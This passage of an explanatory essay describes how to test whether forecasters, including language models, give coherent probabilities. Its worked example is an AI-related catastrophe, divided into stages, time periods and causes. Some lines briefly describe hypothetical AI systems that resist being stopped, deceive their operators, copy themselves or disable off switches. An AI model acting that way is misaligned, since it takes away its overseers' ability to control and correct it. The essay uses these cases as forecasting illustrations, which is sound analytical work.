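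Such questions can come from a list of the ways to avoid the catastrophe. In the running example, these are the three paths of the event tree that don't end in disaster: no dangerous system (0.50), a dangerous system but sound safeguards (0.35), and both conditions without a disaster (0.09). The staged answers of the estimator just described imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the second path. If the estimator gives 0.35 when asked about that whole scenario at once, the mismatch shows that its staged answer about B didn't take A into account. If it gives 0.40, its answers are consistent and it passes the test.

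It matters that the estimator judges each way of escaping as a whole. Carlsmith also wrote positive versions, in which each stage is a chance for things to go well. The six-stage one runs 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and gives a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Comparing the positive and negative versions can show whether the estimator reacts to gloomy or cheerful wording, which was Carlsmith's main purpose. But the positive figures are the original six subtracted from 100%, so an estimator that leans towards 50% at every stage will lean the same way in both versions. Soares notes that the positive format pushes the chance of survival towards 63/64, just as the negative one pushes the chance of catastrophe towards 1/64.

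Soares prefers to compare a list of requirements for catastrophe with a list of requirements for survival. Survival might require at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone aiming to sound moderate might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares offers these numbers as an illustration, not as a personal estimate.) Someone who chose moderate probabilities for both lists could therefore get a 5% risk of catastrophe from the first and a 77.5% risk from the second, which contradict each other.

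The tester has to check the lists before blaming the estimator for that clash. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's requirements, for instance if the research community was not very competent but the problem was easy. Some stages on the survival list are then optional too, so the two products needn't add up to 100%. A list of years avoids this flaw, because humanity must survive every year of a decade to survive the decade.

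The table of orders at the start of this section provides a test for optional stages. A necessary stage has probability 1 once the top event has happened. So the tester can move a stage that might be optional to the end and ask, for example, "Given that power-seeking AI has caused an existential catastrophe by 2070, how likely is it that there were strong incentives to build such systems?" Any answer below 100% means the estimator thinks the catastrophe could happen without that stage.

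Carlsmith saw routes to catastrophe that skip a stage. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident even though it didn't look attractive. Systems that don't meet the APS definition might seek power too. Carlsmith therefore called the 5% a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. On those figures, all six stages would hold in about 72% to 84% of the catastrophes. An estimator with Carlsmith's views could correctly give 6% or 7% as a direct answer and 5% as a recombined one, because the direct question also covers catastrophes that skip a stage.

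Soares puts more weight on these other routes, mainly accidental deployment and surprises that violate some clause of the argument. Carlsmith doubts that they make up anywhere near half of the total. Without settling this, the tester can either ask for the probability of a catastrophe in which at least one stage fails and add it to the product, or restrict the direct question to catastrophes in which every stage holds. Asking about the extra routes one at a time complicates the test, because people often raise their estimates when they see the possibilities spelled out.

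### What a reordered set must satisfy

A reordered set of questions is equivalent to the original if it meets these conditions:

- Each stage keeps the same wording, threshold and dates in every order.
- Each question is conditional on all the stages that come before it in that order, and on nothing else.
- The top event can't happen unless every stage holds. If it can, the set includes the remaining routes.
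- When every stage holds, the top event has happened.
- No question has a condition that is impossible, because the probability of anything given an impossible event is undefined.

The following set looks reasonable but breaks two of them. It adds a stage to the running example, in which governments ignore a public warning about the dangerous system. This stage has probability 0.5 when A and B hold. Disaster then follows with probability 0.6 if governments have ignored a warning and 0.2 if they haven't, which averages to the original 0.4.

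1. How likely is it that the safeguards have a serious gap? (0.2)
2. How likely is it that a dangerous system is in wide use? (0.5)
3. Given both, how likely is it that governments ignore a public warning? (0.5)
4. Given all three, how likely is the disaster? (0.6)

The answers in brackets are all correct, yet they multiply to 0.03, half the true probability. A perfect estimator would fail this test.

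The second question is missing the condition "given that the safeguards have a serious gap". With it added, the answer becomes 0.75 and the product rises to 0.045. The third stage is also optional, because a disaster can happen with no warning to ignore. That requires a fifth question, about the probability of disaster given A and B but no ignored warning. Its answer is 0.2, so this route contributes 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015. The two routes together give 0.06.

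## How can the time period be split?

The tester can also split the decade from the start of 2027 to the end of 2036 into shorter periods, ask about every one, and combine the answers.

The cumulative probability of an event by some date is the probability that it has happened by then. Survival is the probability that it hasn't, so the two sum to 1. The hazard of a period is the probability that the event happens in that period, given that it hasn't happened before the period starts.

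To survive two periods, the world must survive the first, with probability 1 − h₁, and then the second given that it survived the first, with probability 1 − h₂. The chain rule says to multiply these. With n periods,

P(by T) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

Medical researchers use the same formula. The cancer model in *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (2026) divides the years after treatment into intervals and predicts the hazard of recurrence in each. Multiplying the chances of no recurrence in each interval up to year five gives the chance of five years without recurrence.

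In the running example, suppose the hazard is 2% for 2027–2031 and 4.08% for 2032–2036. Out of 10,000 equally likely futures, 200 have the disaster in the first five years. Of the 9,800 that remain, 400 (4.08%) have it in the next five. The total is 600, or 6%. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 0.98 × 0.9592 ≈ 0.06.

A constant yearly hazard h can produce the same 6% total over the decade. Solving 1 − (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.06 gives h = 1 − 0.94^(1/10), or about 0.617%. The two versions give the same probability of disaster within the decade but spread it differently across the years.

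Suppose an estimator gives a direct answer of 6% but puts the hazard of each of the ten years at 1%. Its recombined answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which is 1.6 times the direct one. The answers are incoherent, but the cause may just be rounding. If the estimator only answers in whole percentages, 1% is the closest it can get to 0.617%, the constant yearly hazard that gives 6% over ten years, and the error repeats every year. Two five-year hazards rounded to 2% and 4% recombine to 5.9%, which is close to the direct answer. A tester can therefore reduce the rounding error by using fewer, longer periods or by asking for answers in a form such as "1 in 160".

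### Three ways to ask about time

| Type of question | Example | Correct answer | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Will an AI-related disaster have killed ten million people by the end of 2036? | 6% (2% for the end of 2031) | Subtract the earlier deadline to get the period between |
| Period | Will the first such disaster happen in 2032–2036? | 4% | Add the periods |
| Hazard | If none has happened by the end of 2031, will one happen in 2032–2036? | 4.08% | Multiply the chances of survival, subtract from 1 |

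A deadline question and a period question can differ only in a preposition. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a language model to write forecasting questions. In its instructions, "by" a month means any time from now until then, and "in" a month means during that month only.

The word "first" in the period question also matters, because disasters can recur. If a disaster in 2027–2031 would leave a 50% chance of another in 2032–2036, the chance of any disaster in the later period is 4% + (2% × 50%) = 5%. Adding the 2% for the earlier period gives 7%, although the chance of at least one disaster in the decade is still 6%.

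It is easy to mix up period and hazard questions. An estimator that overlooks "if none has happened" will answer 4% instead of 4.08%, and the recombined answer will be 5.92% instead of 6%. Hardly anyone would notice. The same confusion does much more damage when the risk is large, as ten equal yearly answers show:

| Each yearly answer | Total if these are period answers | Total if these are hazards |
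|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 6% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 65.1% |
| 20% | 200% | 89.3% |

For small risks, the relative error is roughly half the total risk, so the error on a 6% risk is about 3% of that 6%. The period reading is impossible at the bottom of the table because no event can have a 200% chance.

Prompts for AI forecasters often don't make clear whether the probability for an interval should be the chance that the event falls in it or the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in it given that it hasn't happened earlier. One prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) advises the model to consider several time spans, and suggests that a forecaster who gives an event 40% in twelve months might give it 10% in three. These figures are coherent if the event has a 10% chance of falling in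 each quarter, but the hazard must then rise from 10% in the first quarter to 14.3% in the last. A constant hazard of 10% a quarter gives only 34% over the year, and a constant hazard of about 12% gives 40%. Another prompt, in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), tells the model to estimate "the probability for each interval" and then consider how the probabilities compound. A model could interpret that as asking for either kind of probability.

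### Which tests are strict

Some relations between these answers hold whatever the world is like:

- A later deadline can't have a lower probability than an earlier one.
- The probability by the end of 2036 equals the probability by the end of 2031 plus the probability that the first disaster comes in 2032–2036.
- The hazard of a period is at least as high as the answer to the period question, because the period answer is the hazard multiplied by the chance of getting that far.

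The rule about deadlines is the easiest to check on a large scale. *EveryQuery* (2026) presents a model that predicts from a patient's health records whether a given medical code will appear within a chosen window. Its design does not force the probability to rise as the window grows. With a tolerance of 0.001, its predictions never fell as the window grew for 98.5% of the patient-and-code pairs in one hospital dataset and 87.5% in another. The model therefore broke the rule for one pair in eight in the second dataset, even though it was built for this kind of question.

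This check is weak, however, because it allows the two estimates to be equal. An estimator that gives 6% for a disaster by the end of 2031 and 6% by the end of 2036 passes, even though those answers imply no chance of a first disaster in 2032–2036. A period or hazard question about those years will expose the inconsistency if the estimator gives any answer above zero.

Other comparisons depend on an assumption about the hazard. If an estimator gives 2% for 2027–2031 and 6% for the whole decade, a tester who assumes a constant hazard will expect 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% for the decade and wrongly count the 6% as an error, because the hazard might well rise as dangerous systems spread. Ten yearly hazards of 1% imply a 9.6% risk over the decade, but a tester can't calculate that risk from an answer of 1% for 2027 without assuming hazards for the other nine years.

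The hazard can also fall when the underlying yearly risk is constant, because the estimator learns from survival. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to the world being fragile, with a 20% chance of disaster every year, and a 50% probability to the world being safe, with no chance of disaster. The hazard for the first year is 10%. Each year without a disaster makes the safe world more likely, and by the tenth year the hazard is down to 2.4%. The correct probability of disaster over the decade is 44.6%, whereas a constant hazard of 10% would give 65.1%.

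The condition "given none before" is therefore easy to misapply. An estimator that repeats its first-year answer for every later year ignores the evidence from nine years without a disaster. In this example, that mistake adds about twenty percentage points to the recombined answer.

### When does a disaster happen?

Adding up the estimates for separate periods only works if every disaster belongs to exactly one period. Suppose a disaster kills six million people in late 2031 and five million more in early 2032. If the threshold is ten million deaths within the period, the disaster counts for the decade but not for either shorter period, so even an estimator with perfect foresight would fail the test.

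The remedy is to date the disaster by the moment its death toll, counted from the start of 2027, reaches ten million. Flood forecasters do something similar. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) gives an example from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology in which the event is the first time a river rises above the major flood level, so a flood has a single date however long it lasts.

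This definition also affects the hazard question, because "given no disaster before 2032" now includes a future in which six million people have already died and the toll is still rising. An estimator that overlooks such a future will give too low a number. "Given that no AI-related disaster has yet killed ten million people" is clumsier but makes this mistake less likely.

A tester also needs a rule for delayed deaths. The running example counts only deaths up to the end of 2036, so it excludes a disaster in 2035 that causes a famine and reaches a toll of ten million in 2038. A tester could instead date a disaster by its beginning and include all later deaths, but then nobody could settle the question in 2036. Either rule works if it is applied to every question. If the direct question includes later deaths and the period questions don't, the direct answer should be higher.

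Ambiguous end dates cause smaller errors. "By 2036" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and at a constant hazard a probability of 5.4% under the first reading becomes 6% under the second. "2027 to 2031" and "2031 to 2036" overlap by a year if both include all of 2031. Time zones matter very little over a decade, but if the periods are only a day or two long, the tester has to specify one, because 11 pm on 31 December 2031 in London is already 2032 in Beijing.

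Even with careful wording, models can get dates wrong. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) asked models whether a deadline had passed, which only requires comparing two times stated in the text. Rewording the question without changing its meaning lowered accuracy by 30 to 60 percentage points. In *Time as Structure* (2026), a test on legal time limits, smaller models failed to apply a rule that ends the limit one day early, and one reached the right deadline only because two errors cancelled out. The frontier model avoided most arithmetic errors, but all four models disagreed with the tribunal by 206 days over the extent of a single continuing act. That question requires judgment and is closer to dating a slow disaster.

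### How people handle the length of a period

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that forecasters would pay too little attention to the length of the period in a question. He expected this to resemble earlier findings that people's concern about dying birds hardly depended on whether there were 2,000 or 200,000. People asked whether a government will fall within six months would weigh the arguments for and against, then report how strong the case felt, whatever the deadline.

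Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, tested this in 2012. They asked some forecasters, chosen at random, how likely Syria's Assad regime was to fall within three months, and asked others about six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, the top 2% in the tournaments, gave 15% and 24%.

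Both pairs obey the rule that an event can't be less likely by a later deadline. But the ordinary forecasters' figures imply that a regime with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would have only a 1.7% chance of falling in the next three if it survived. The superforecasters' figures imply 10.6%, which is much more plausible. No one answered both versions, so these are contradictions between group figures, as with the AI researchers whose forecasts shifted when the survey fixed the years instead of the probabilities. The Syrian question was also an extreme case. On other questions, ordinary forecasters adjusted for the length of the period, but not enough. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes sensitivity to scope, including time, as a skill that superforecasters acquired.

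Tetlock has proposed using such comparisons when events are too rare for forecasts to be scored against outcomes. His example in *Edge Master Class 2015* is a person who gives the same probability of being paralysed in a car accident in the next week and in the next year. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that someone could make this mistake and still be a pretty good judge. His objection is fair if both numbers are tiny and no decision depends on the difference. But if the yearly estimate really describes a week, someone who uses it to buy a year's insurance could be relying on a number about fifty times too low.

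If an estimator neglects the length of the period, its recombined answer will usually exceed its direct answer. For example, if someone gives 40% for any three months and 40% for any six, their three-month estimates compound to 64% over six months. Time preferences may bias estimates in the other direction. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that they distort forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, and argues that they should lead people to overestimate risks, more so at longer horizons. That would inflate the direct answer for a decade more than the answers for single years. However, the median forecast horizon in the sample was only 118 days, so applying the result to decades is an extrapolation.

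Other experiments also compare one long interval with its parts, but they measure preferences. *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) studied how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. To take an invented example, someone might value $100 in two years at $70 today, but take off 20% for each year when considering the years separately, which leaves $64. Read calls this subadditive discounting, and found strong evidence of it in all three of his choice experiments. *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting* (Read and Roelofsma, 2003) found it again when participants stated matching amounts instead of choosing between options. For short intervals, however, *Interval effects* (Scholten and Read, 2004) found the reverse.

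These discounting results can't show whether people, let alone language models, give incoherent probabilities when a period is divided. Discount factors multiply across intervals just as survival probabilities do, but they reflect how much a person minds waiting, which isn't a claim about the world.

### Nested questions in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark for language models, includes a large test of the inequality rule. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved before 11 October 2025. Many events have several possible outcomes, and some of these are nested by price or by deadline. For example, if bitcoin ends 2026 above $220,000, it also ends the year above $200,000, so the first outcome can't be more likely than the second.

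A language model identified the chains of nested outcomes. Each chain's score is the share of neighbouring pairs whose probabilities the forecaster puts in a permissible order, and the final score averages over chains and then events. Across 21 models and settings, the final score ranged from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. GPT-5 scored lower with less effort, at 0.990 on the medium setting and 0.962 on minimal. A separate score measured how often the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 1, within a small tolerance, and every model scored between 0.993 and 0.996.

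Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of mature logical reasoning. But the test was easy, because each model forecast all of an event's outcomes together and saw the current market prices, which traders had already pushed into roughly the right order. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that forecasting systems usually receive each question separately, and that they then often break elementary rules, for example by giving a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

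The nested score also doesn't penalize ties. A model that gave a probability of 10% for every bitcoin price would score 1, and so would one that gave the same probability of disaster for every deadline from 2027 to 2036.

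## How can a catastrophe be divided by cause?

Dividing a catastrophe by cause is harder than dividing a decade into years, because causes can overlap. Suppose criminals steal an AI system to attack a country's power grid, and the system then does far more damage than they wanted and resists their attempts to stop it. Misuse and loss of control both contributed, and perhaps neither would have been enough alone. No one has a complete list of causes, either. A tester who asks about each cause and adds up the answers may therefore count some disasters twice and leave others out.

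In the running example, the disaster happens in 60 of 1,000 equally likely futures. Say that misuse contributes if someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and that loss of control contributes if an AI system keeps doing harm despite people's attempts to stop it. The 60 disasters divide like this (the numbers are again invented):

| What contributed | Futures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Misuse only | 15 |
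| Loss of control only | 20 |
| Both | 15 |
| Neither | 10 |

A disaster with neither cause might come from an AI-designed vaccine with a fatal flaw that nobody noticed.

Misuse contributed to disaster in 30 futures (3%), loss of control contributed in 35 (3.5%), and 10 disasters (1%) involved neither. These add up to 7.5% instead of 6% because 15 disasters involved both causes and are counted twice.

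Each figure is the probability that the disaster happens and that the cause contributes to it. This differs from the probability that the cause occurs at all. For example, the probability that someone will misuse an AI system before 2037 is close to 100%, because people already do.

### Making the causes add up

One repair is to subtract the overlap, which mathematicians call inclusion and exclusion. If M is a disaster to which misuse contributed and L is one to which loss of control contributed, then

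P(M or L) = P(M) + P(L) − P(M and L).

That gives 3% + 3.5% − 1.5% = 5%, and the 1% with neither cause brings the total to 6%.

With three causes, the tester adds their probabilities, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and then adds back the overlap of all three, because the subtraction removes it once too often. With n causes, the tester must ask for 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, which is 7 for three causes and 1,023 for ten, so the method is practical only for short lists.

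Leaving out the overlap question turns the equation into a pair of inequalities. P(M or L) could then be anything from 3.5%, if every misuse disaster also involved loss of control, to 6.5%, if none did. Any direct answer between 4.5% and 7.5% would pass the consistency test.

The overlap between M and L needs its own question, because multiplying their probabilities would be correct only if they were independent. Multiplying gives 0.03 × 0.035, or about 0.1% of futures, far below the correct 1.5%. M and L both include the disaster itself, so if one of them has happened, the other is much more likely. Loss of control contributed in half of the 30 futures with a misuse disaster, compared with 3.5% of all futures.

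Another repair is to assign every disaster to exactly one cause, so that nothing overlaps:

P(C) = P(C, mainly from misuse) + P(C, mainly from loss of control) + P(C, mainly from something else).

If misuse is the main cause of 5 of the 15 mixed disasters and loss of control is the main cause of the other 10, the parts are 2%, 3% and 1%, which add up to 6%.

The weakness of this rule is that "main" is open to interpretation. An estimator might treat the power-grid disaster as mainly misuse when asked about misuse, and as mainly loss of control when asked about loss of control. It would then count the disaster twice, even though the probability it assigns to the disaster is the same each time. The first cause is easier to identify, since the theft clearly came before the loss of control. If misuse came first in 12 of the 15 mixed disasters, sorting by first cause gives parts of 2.7%, 2.3%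 and 1%. These differ from the main-cause figures, but the total is still 6%.

A priority rule leaves even less to judgment. The tester counts a disaster as misuse if misuse contributed at all, as loss of control if that contributed without misuse, and as "other" if neither did. The parts are 3% for misuse, 2% for loss of control without misuse, and 1% for other. Reversing the priority gives 3.5% for loss of control, 1.5% for misuse without loss of control, and 1% for other. The tester can also use the two versions to check the overlap, since 3% − 1.5% and 3.5% − 2% must both equal the estimate given for disasters with both causes.

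The shares of disasters that would be averted by removing each cause can't be used to divide the total, because they can add up to more than 100%. If each mixed disaster needed both causes, ending misuse would avert 30 of the 60 disasters (50%) and ending loss of control would avert 35 (58%). Removing all other causes would avert another 17%. Each figure is correct, but they sum to 125% because either of the first two measures would avert the 15 mixed disasters, which are therefore counted twice.

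A tester can also ask for each cause's share of the risk, for example "If the disaster happens, how likely is it that misuse is the main cause?" The correct answer is one third. Shares add up to 100% whatever the total risk is, so they can't test the 6% by themselves. But dividing the probability of a disaster mainly due to one cause by that cause's share gives a separate estimate of the total, which is 2% ÷ 1/3 = 6% for misuse and 3% ÷ 1/2 = 6% for loss of control.

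Both repairs depend on a third, which is to add an explicit case for any other cause. Without it, the main causes add up to only 5%, and the tester learns only that the direct answer shouldn't be lower than that. The wording of this case should ensure that the list covers every possibility, for example "a disaster in which neither misuse nor loss of control was the main cause, or in which there was no single main cause". The list is then complete even if the tester has thought of only a few causes, but the estimator has to think of the rest.

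### Out of sight

People are bad at that. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied it with a tree showing why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two pruned versions each lacked three of the named branches, and the instructions warned that the remaining ones probably didn't cover everything. Groups of college students each saw one tree and divided 100 starting failures among its branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report these averages:

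| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
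| Coherent figure for "other" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

A coherent estimate for "other" would add the shares of the missing branches to the original 7.8%. The branches missing from the first pruned tree had accounted for 39 percentage points, but "other" rose by only 6.2 points, or 16% of what it should have gained. On the second pruned tree, it rose by 28% of what it should have gained. The students assigned the rest to the branches that were still shown.

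Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave "other" 6%. Another 16 saw the first pruned tree and gave "other" 21.5%, when a coherent answer would have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%, though the groups of mechanics were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted too little but were less biased than people who knew less.

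In these experiments the shares had to add up to 100%, so the total couldn't change. A second study also asked about the total, and people who saw a pruned tree judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely. The same error would lower a risk estimate. If a tester drops misuse from the list, "any other cause" should rise from 1% to 3%. An estimator that moved only 16% of those 2 points, the same fraction as the students, would give 1.3%, and its recombined answer would be 4.3% rather than 6%.

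### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a general account of such results. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for the judged probability that A is true rather than B, when exactly one of them is:

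P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A second formula describes what happens when the judge sees the parts. "Homicide" (H) means the same as "homicide by an acquaintance (Hₐ) or by a stranger (Hₛ)", but their support can differ:

s(H) ≤ s(Hₐ or Hₛ) ≤ s(Hₐ) + s(Hₛ).

Spelling out the parts is called unpacking. It can raise support by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten, or by drawing attention to ones they already knew about.

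In the running example, suppose "no disaster" has a support of 94 and "a disaster" has a support of 6. The direct answer is then 6/100, or 6%. If "a disaster from misuse, loss of control or any other cause" brings more to mind and has a support of 8, the answer for the same event rises to 8/102, or 7.8%. If the tester instead asks about each cause separately, with supports of 3, 4 and 2 and a support of 94 for the alternative each time, the answers are 3.1%, 4.1% and 2.1%, and the recombined answer is their sum, 9.3%. Unpacking the alternative lowers the estimate. If a list of ways to avoid disaster raises the support for "no disaster" to 110, the direct answer drops to 6/116, or 5.2%.

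In an experiment on causes of death in the United States, people put the probability of a natural cause at 58%. Other people gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. These three categories together cover all natural causes, so the two totals should have matched.

Experts do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart-attack patient to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician gave the probability of one of four outcomes, chosen at random:

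- dying in hospital (14%)
- leaving hospital but dying within a year (26%)
- living for between one and ten years (55%)
- living for more than ten years (69%)

The patient must have exactly one of these four outcomes, but the average estimates add up to 164% rather than 100%. The 95% confidence interval for the sum ran from 134% to 194%, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Each physician judged only one outcome, so no physician gave contradictory estimates.

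The formula shows how an excess of this size can arise. Suppose four outcomes have equal support, but people give an unspecified "anything else" only half the combined support of the outcomes it contains. For each outcome, "anything else" then has 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times that outcome's support, so people judge its probability to be 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four estimates add up to 160%.

The excess disappears when there are only two outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. An estimator with this bias would therefore pass a negation check but fail when the tester splits the catastrophe into causes.

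Koehler and colleagues found that most individuals gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. They told 115 Stanford students and staff which course an imaginary student had taken, and asked for the probability of each of four majors in separate questions. The student had one of the four majors, yet only seven participants gave totals of 100% or less. Totals were higher for courses that suited all four majors, such as statistics, than for courses that suited none of them well, such as modern physics.

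Evidence that fits every possibility can raise the estimates for all of them, when it should raise some only at the expense of others. A briefing about dangerous AI capabilities might have this effect, since it makes both misuse and loss of control seem more plausible as causes of a disaster. The tester should therefore give the estimator the same background text with every question. Otherwise, the briefing may account for part of the gap between direct and recombined answers. It may also help to ask in how many of 1,000 futures the disaster happens, because Tversky and Koehler found that the total for the parts exceeded the estimate for the whole by less when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

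### When more detail lowers the answer

Naming more possibilities can also lower people's probability estimates. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) reports two studies in which people very often rated "A or B" as less likely than A or B alone. They seemed to be averaging the two likelihoods, and had not misread "or" to mean "but not both".

An estimator that averages in this way might give 3% for a disaster mainly from loss of control and 1% for one from other causes. It would then give 2% for "loss of control or any other cause", when the correct figure is the sum, 4%. Each unlikely cause the tester adds to the description would lower the answer further, whereas under support theory it would raise the answer or leave it unchanged. Listing examples in a direct question is therefore risky, because they could move the answer either way. It is safer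 to ask the direct question without examples and test a version with them separately.

### The pull towards equal shares

The number of cases on a list can distort the answers as well. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, show that judged probabilities lean towards an equal share for each case that the analyst happens to list. They suggest that people begin with equal shares and don't move far enough away from them when they consider the evidence. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* turns this into a formula, a weighted mixture of the support for a case and a prior belief that all the cases are equally likely. A simple version is

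judged probability = (1 − w) × own view + w × 1/n,

where n is the number of cases and w is the strength of the pull.

This could explain the result of another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues at least as well as forgetting does. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more named diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but on the long list the three added diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" got 69% in total. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the increase to unpacking, which they say reminded doctors of diseases or made them more salient. But gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, which is close to the equal shares that someone with no medical knowledge might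 have given, 33% (one case in three) and 17% (one in six).

A pull towards equal shares can't by itself explain the results from the pruned fault trees. If people had ignored all evidence and given every branch an equal share, the total for the four branches that became "other" on each pruned tree would have fallen 32 points, from 4/7 (57%) on the full tree to 1/4 (25%) on the pruned one. The actual falls were 33 and 38 points, yet people's shares on the full tree ranged from 5% to 26%, so they were clearly not ignoring the evidence. Some forgetting must have been involved. But Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, which a pull towards equal shares would produce.

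People may assign equal probabilities to cases they have listed only in their heads. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, gives the example of a question about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. One wording may bring to mind two cases, that Sunday is the hottest or it isn't, and so suggest a probability of one half, while another may bring to mind the seven days and suggest one seventh.

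This bias can matter a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose an estimator would put the risk at 6% without the bias, but its answer is pulled toward equal probabilities for all listed cases with weight w = 0.1. With two cases (disaster and no disaster), its estimate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 50% = 10.4%. With four cases (no disaster, misuse, loss of control and other causes), three are disasters, so its total estimate is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 75% = 12.9%.

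### Telling the biases apart

Both unpacking and the pull towards equal shares can make the parts add up to more than the whole. The estimator from the support-theory example gave 6% directly and 9.3% when its separate answers were added. The estimator with the pull towards equal shares gives 10.4% directly. When the tester asks about each cause separately, it treats each question as having two cases and answers 6.8% for misuse, 7.7% for loss of control and 5.9% for other causes, or 20.4% in total. So a total above the direct estimate shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify which bias is responsible.

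Unpacking affects estimates through the content of a description, while the pull towards equal shares depends on the number of cases. The tester can separate the two effects by varying the detail in the description while holding the number of cases fixed, or the reverse.

In each version of the test, the estimator divides 100% among the cases on one list. Every list has one case for no disaster, one for a disaster caused mainly by misuse, and one for a disaster with any other main cause. The lists differ only in how they present loss of control. The plain version has a single loss-of-control case with no examples. The detailed version also has a single case, but its description includes examples of systems that copy themselves to other computers, deceive their operators or disable their off switches. The split version has two cases with no examples, one for loss of control that begins in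 an odd-numbered month and one for loss of control that begins in an even-numbered month.

The table shows the total that each of three invented estimators would give for loss of control. The second has the supports from the earlier example, and the added detail raises its support for loss of control from 4 to 5. The third has a pull of 0.1.

| Version | Coherent | Swayed by detail | Drawn to equal shares |
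|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (4 cases) | 3.0% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Detailed (4 cases) | 3.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Split (5 cases) | 3.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% |

In the last column, loss of control is one of four cases in the plain version and gets 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 1/4. In the split version, it accounts for two of five cases, so the last term rises to 0.1 × 2/5. The split adds no information about the danger, so a coherent estimator must give the same total in both versions. The effect grows with finer splits. If loss of control were split into twelve cases, one for each month, the third estimator would give it a total of 10.7%.

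The tester should use a fresh conversation for every version and repeat it several times to separate the effect from ordinary variation. Requiring the answers to add up to 100% hides any excess within a list, so the tester should compare totals between versions. In Prophet Arena, models saw all the outcomes at once and their probabilities summed to nearly 1, but this doesn't rule out either bias.

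The calendar split may not distinguish a pull toward equal probabilities from the effect of attention. Merely mentioning a case can raise the probability people give it, as the heart-attack outcomes suggest, since nobody needed reminding that a patient might live for between one and ten years. An estimator swayed by attention might therefore also give more to the two halves than to the whole. To distinguish the two effects, the tester can use an extremely unlikely case, splitting loss of control into disasters that begin on a 29 February and disasters that begin on any other day. The decade has 3,653 days, and three of them are 29 February, so if all days are equally likely, the first case should get about 0.0025%. If attention doubled the support for that case, its probability would rise to about 0.005%, but a pull of 0.1 toward equal probabilities across five cases would raise it to 2%.

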